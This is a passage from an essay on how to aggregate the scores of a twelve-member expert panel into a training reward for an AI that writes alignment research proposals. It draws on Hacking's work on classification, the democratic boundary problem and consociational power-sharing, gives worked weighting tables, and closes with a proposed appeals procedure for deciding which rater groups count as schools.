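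Hacking stresses that names don't do this by themselves. The process also involves the people classified, experts, institutions such as clinics, and what experts and the public believe about the condition. Hacking also gave up the earlier idea that some kinds of people form a distinct "interactive" class. So the theory doesn't imply that every label will change a panel, and an operator has to look for a way that a particular label could.

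Naming a school can lead members of a rating panel to score as they think the school would. Suppose one of the four ambitious researchers privately thinks that P deserves 0.65, while the other three still give it 0.20. If all four score honestly, P wins under the equal-school rule by 0.631 to 0.625. But suppose the operator has named the group "the ambitious school" and published a description of how its members judge. The researcher wonders whether a loyal member would praise a detector that nobody fully understands, and gives P 0.20 like the others. Q then wins by 0.625 to 0.575. Unlike a pragmatist who rates strategically to help P win, the researcher gains nothing and may not feel dishonest.

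Naming a group also makes it look more stable, because its members then agree more. An operator who tested stability only after the naming would mistake an effect of the label for evidence that the label was right. The operator should test stability on scores from before the naming, and refer to the groups only by letter when dealing with raters until it has decided whether to recognise them.

Alignment researchers are better able to resist being classified than psychiatric patients were, because they are experts themselves and can argue with a description they dislike. Hacking's London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* lists such resistance among the forces that shape classifications, and describes people taking back control from the experts, sometimes by creating experts and institutions of their own. A name can also help a scattered minority organize. Researchers who discover that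 others share their outlook may start to meet, publish and choose a spokesperson, so the school may become real partly because someone named it. No study seems to have measured any of these effects on a rating panel.

### The boundary problem

Before the raters can vote on which groups are schools, someone has to decide how to count their votes. Suppose the question is whether the four ambitious researchers should count as a school with half the weight, and everyone votes for their own side's interest. If each person has one vote, the answer is no, by eight to four. If each group has one vote, the result is a tie. Whoever chooses to count by person assumes that schools have no special standing, and whoever chooses to count by group assumes that they do, so choosing either method means taking a side before anyone votes.

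Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. A democracy needs a demos, meaning the people entitled to take part in its decisions. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, describe a regress. If a group is to decide democratically who belongs to the demos, another group must first decide democratically who belongs to that one, and so on without end. The political theorist F. G. Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory can't resolve disputes about boundaries, because democracy presupposes a group that already exists.

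Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that Whelan conflates two meanings of democracy. As a decision method, democracy is a tool for achieving some further goal, such as making people as well off as possible, and the right voters are those whose participation would achieve that goal. As an ideal, democracy includes its own rule for who takes part, the all-affected principle, under which people should have influence over decisions that affect them in relevant ways. For example, Icelanders should have a say over the hair spray used by teachers at a school in Waco, Texas, if it destroys the ozone layer, but not over the school's curriculum.

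Whelan objected that this principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius accepts that nobody could run a government that way, but thinks the principle can still be a standard for judging real institutions. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the demos should follow the boundaries of the state instead of changing with each decision. That is of little use to an operator whose raters may live in several countries.

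Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If an AI's research influences how safe later systems are, it affects almost everyone, and the twelve raters on the panel are a tiny fraction of those people. So the raters' agreement about how to divide the weight could not make the division democratic.

Arrhenius's point about decision methods is more useful here. The equal-school rule is meant to stop the recruiter from deciding results, and including several schools helps keep any one school's blind spots out of the AI. An operator can therefore ask which groups must count as schools for the rule to achieve these aims. Splitting the pragmatists into five and three does not help if both parts miss the same errors. The operator then has a reason to reject the split without holding a vote, but somebody still has to choose the aims.

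Social choice theory can't determine which groups count as schools either. Baum (2020) separates three decisions in designing an AI that follows society's values: whose views to include, how to identify them, and how to combine them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest ways to make the first decision, such as drawing a representative sample of the people affected or letting them elect representatives. These methods could improve the choice of panel members, but an operator would first have to specify whom the members should represent.

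### Groups fixed in advance or groups that define themselves

Countries that share power between ethnic or religious groups face a similar choice. They can fix the groups in advance, as Lebanon did in its 1943 National Pact and Cyprus did in its 1960 constitution, or let people form groups for themselves, as in Malaysia's flexible coalitions of ethnic parties. In *Power-Sharing, Ethnic Agnosticism, and Political Pragmatism* (1993), the political scientist Arend Lijphart compares these approaches, judges that the Malaysian system worked much better, and recommends self-determination.

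Lijphart prefers proportional representation, under which any group can form a party and win seats in proportion to its votes. Lijphart calls this "agnostic", because nobody has to agree beforehand on which groups matter, or even on whether the society is divided. In the article, Lijphart was responding to Rupert Taylor, who had criticised Lijphart's South Africa proposals for treating ethnic divisions as primordial. Lijphart concedes having leaned towards this view in earlier writings, but argues that power-sharing doesn't depend on it.

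Critics find faults in both approaches. *Political marginalization of “Others” in consociational regimes* (Stojanović, 2018) finds that systems that guarantee seats to the main groups typically marginalise citizens who belong to none of them. The political scientist Allison McCulloch accepts that fixing groups in advance can harden divisions, but doubts that self-determination will often be adopted, because people usually negotiate power-sharing settlements when their group identities divide them most, and each group then wants a guaranteed share.

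A researcher who favours AI-assisted interpretability would be an "Other" on a panel that recognised only pragmatists and the ambitious school. Lijphart's alternative would avoid this. If each school's weight matched its number of members, the result would always be the pooled mean, so nobody would need to decide which groups were schools, and a school would gain nothing by splitting. But on a panel the recruiter, not the voters, determines each school's size, so this weighting would again let the recruiter decide the results.

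A rule for the panel could compromise between equal and proportional shares by weighting groups by size but capping each group's share. *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* considers a cap on seats as one of two ways elections could give minorities extra seats without naming them in advance.

| Rule for two groups of eight and four | Pragmatists' share | P | Q | Higher reward |
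|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 66.7% | 0.700 | 0.583 | P |
| Proportional, with a cap of 60% | 60% | 0.650 | 0.600 | P |
| Proportional to the square root of size | 58.6% | 0.639 | 0.604 | P |
| Proportional, with a cap of 50% | 50% | 0.575 | 0.625 | Q |

These rules don't mention any school, but whoever chooses between a 50% and a 60% cap also chooses between Q and P. The pragmatists could also avoid either cap by splitting into two groups of four, each with a third of the weight.

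### Four possible deciders

The laboratory that trains the AI has a strong practical claim to decide. It has the data, it can act quickly, and outsiders know whom to blame if the AI learns to write bad research. But it also has an interest in the result. A laboratory whose own interpretability team does pragmatic work would gain from a reward that favoured proposals like P. It could make P win without changing any scores, by recognising the five and the three pragmatists as separate schools.

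This could happen without bad faith, because staff may notice fine distinctions among colleagues they know well and see their rivals as a single camp. It could also be deliberate. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers how interested parties might bias an AI that follows society's views, including by changing who counts. Conitzer and colleagues worry that developers who correct people's feedback for supposed biases could use that power to remove inconvenient opinions. A laboratory could similarly treat an unwelcome minority as noise.

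A laboratory that recognised no schools would still not be neutral. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that every way of combining differing preferences involves value judgements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies one such judgement in the standard method of learning a reward from comparisons. The method ranks answers much as a Borda count does, so it tends to favour compromises over answers that one group loves and another rejects.

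Raters know best whether a proposed group matches a real difference in how they think, and they are the people being labelled, so they have a good claim to a say in the decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that involving stakeholders in such decisions doesn't guarantee good outcomes but is necessary for meaningful control of AI. However, that argument covers everyone with a stake in the AI, and raters have a special interest. Because the equal-school rule rewards splitting, each school would have a reason when negotiating to claim new divisions among its own members and deny divisions within other schools. McCulloch's point about guaranteed shares suggests that schools would bargain hardest when they disagreed most about research.

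An independent body would gain nothing from either division. It could read raters' reasons, hear people who fit no group, and overrule the laboratory. Courts sometimes play this role in power-sharing systems. McCulloch notes that in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by 14 votes to 3, that Bosnia's constitution contained discriminatory provisions, in a case about the exclusion of Others from presidential elections. Judges who are both independent and competent would be hard to find in alignment research. People who understand the dispute over interpretability well enough to judge it often belong to one of the schools or depend on a laboratory for jobs or grants. Outsiders may be unable to tell a deep disagreement from a difference in vocabulary. If the laboratory appoints the body, it also keeps some of its influence.

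A rule fixed in advance removes discretion once people know which decision would help them. Raters can also plan with it in mind and check that the operator followed it. But the rule is impartial only if the people who write it can't foresee whom it will favour. With twelve known experts, they often can. A laboratory could work out how caps of 50% and 60% would affect proposals like P and Q before choosing between the caps. A fixed rule may also exclude a school that didn't exist when it was written.

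Whoever decides which groups count as schools, some of these problems will remain. The laboratory's conflict of interest is the most serious, because the laboratory already controls recruitment, the algorithm and the training. Letting the raters alone decide would give the decision to two interested parties instead of one.

### A mixed procedure for the twelve raters

The work could instead be divided so that nobody both proposes a group and has the final word on it:

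1. Before scoring starts, the operator publishes the aggregation rule, the tests for recognising a school and the grouping methods it will try.
2. The algorithm proposes groups from past scores, labelled only with letters.
3. Raters accept or reject the proposed groups and explain why.
4. An outside panel hears appeals without seeing how each decision would change the rewards.
5. The operator publishes the rewards under every plausible grouping. It trains on a pair of proposals only if the same one wins under every grouping that survives the appeals.

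Suppose the algorithm proposes group A with five pragmatists, group B with the other three, and group C with the four ambitious researchers. The members of C accept their group and explain that they give lower ratings to fixes that work for unknown reasons. All eight pragmatists accept the split between A and B, which would give them two thirds of the weight. The members of C appeal against that split.

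The outside panel compares the reasons A and B gave for their earlier scores. Both wanted experiments that would help soon and could be measured, and they differed only over file formats for experiment logs. The panel merges the two groups, although all eight had accepted the split. If A and B had consistently expected different methods to fail, the split would have been harder to reject.

One pragmatist then appeals to join C. This is the researcher who trained in the ambitious school and still believes in its aims, but thinks P is excellent. The researcher's publications support the appeal, but most of their scores match the pragmatists'. The panel could reject the appeal, accept it, or give the researcher half a place in each group. The operator publishes what each choice would do, along with two groupings no longer under consideration.

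| Grouping | Status | P | Q | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pragmatists and four ambitious researchers | Stands if the appeal fails | 0.575 | 0.625 | Q |
| The researcher belongs half to each group | Possible compromise | 0.617 | 0.611 | P |
| The researcher joins the ambitious group | Stands if the appeal succeeds | 0.650 | 0.600 | P |
| A, B and C separate | Rejected on appeal | 0.700 | 0.583 | P |
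| No schools, pooled mean | Published for comparison | 0.700 | 0.583 | P |

P wins in four of the five rows, but that majority should not settle the result, because anyone could add more groupings that favour P, much as adding copies of a candidate can distort a Borda count. The result depends on where one researcher is placed. If the outside panel finds the evidence for one placement clear, the operator trains on the winner under that grouping. If the panel thinks more than one placement is reasonable, the operator leaves both P and Q out of training.

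Most pairs may not need this much work. If every member of both schools preferred the same proposal, that proposal would win under any grouping, so the appeal could be postponed.

The procedure can settle whether a proposed split reflects different reasons, and it gives raters someone to complain to about their own placement. It also stops the operator from presenting one grouping as the only possible result. But complaints about a school's weight would still have to go to whoever wrote the aggregation rule.

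Other disputes would shift to how the outside panel is appointed and which groupings are listed as plausible. A laboratory that disliked Q could keep adding doubtful groupings until the pair dropped out of training. The laboratory should therefore have to finalize the list before seeing any scores, and the outside panel should be able to remove entries. An AI trained without contested pairs could also become good at uncontroversial research while learning little about the questions that divide the schools.

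The laboratory could avoid a shared reward by training a separate AI for each school. Gârbacea recommends personal rewards for ordinary users, and Conitzer and colleagues compare separate systems to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. One AI could then write proposals like P, and another could write proposals like Q. The schools would still compete for computing power and for influence over which findings the laboratory acted on. If every recognised school were entitled to its own AI, the laboratory would have even more reason to care which groups counted.
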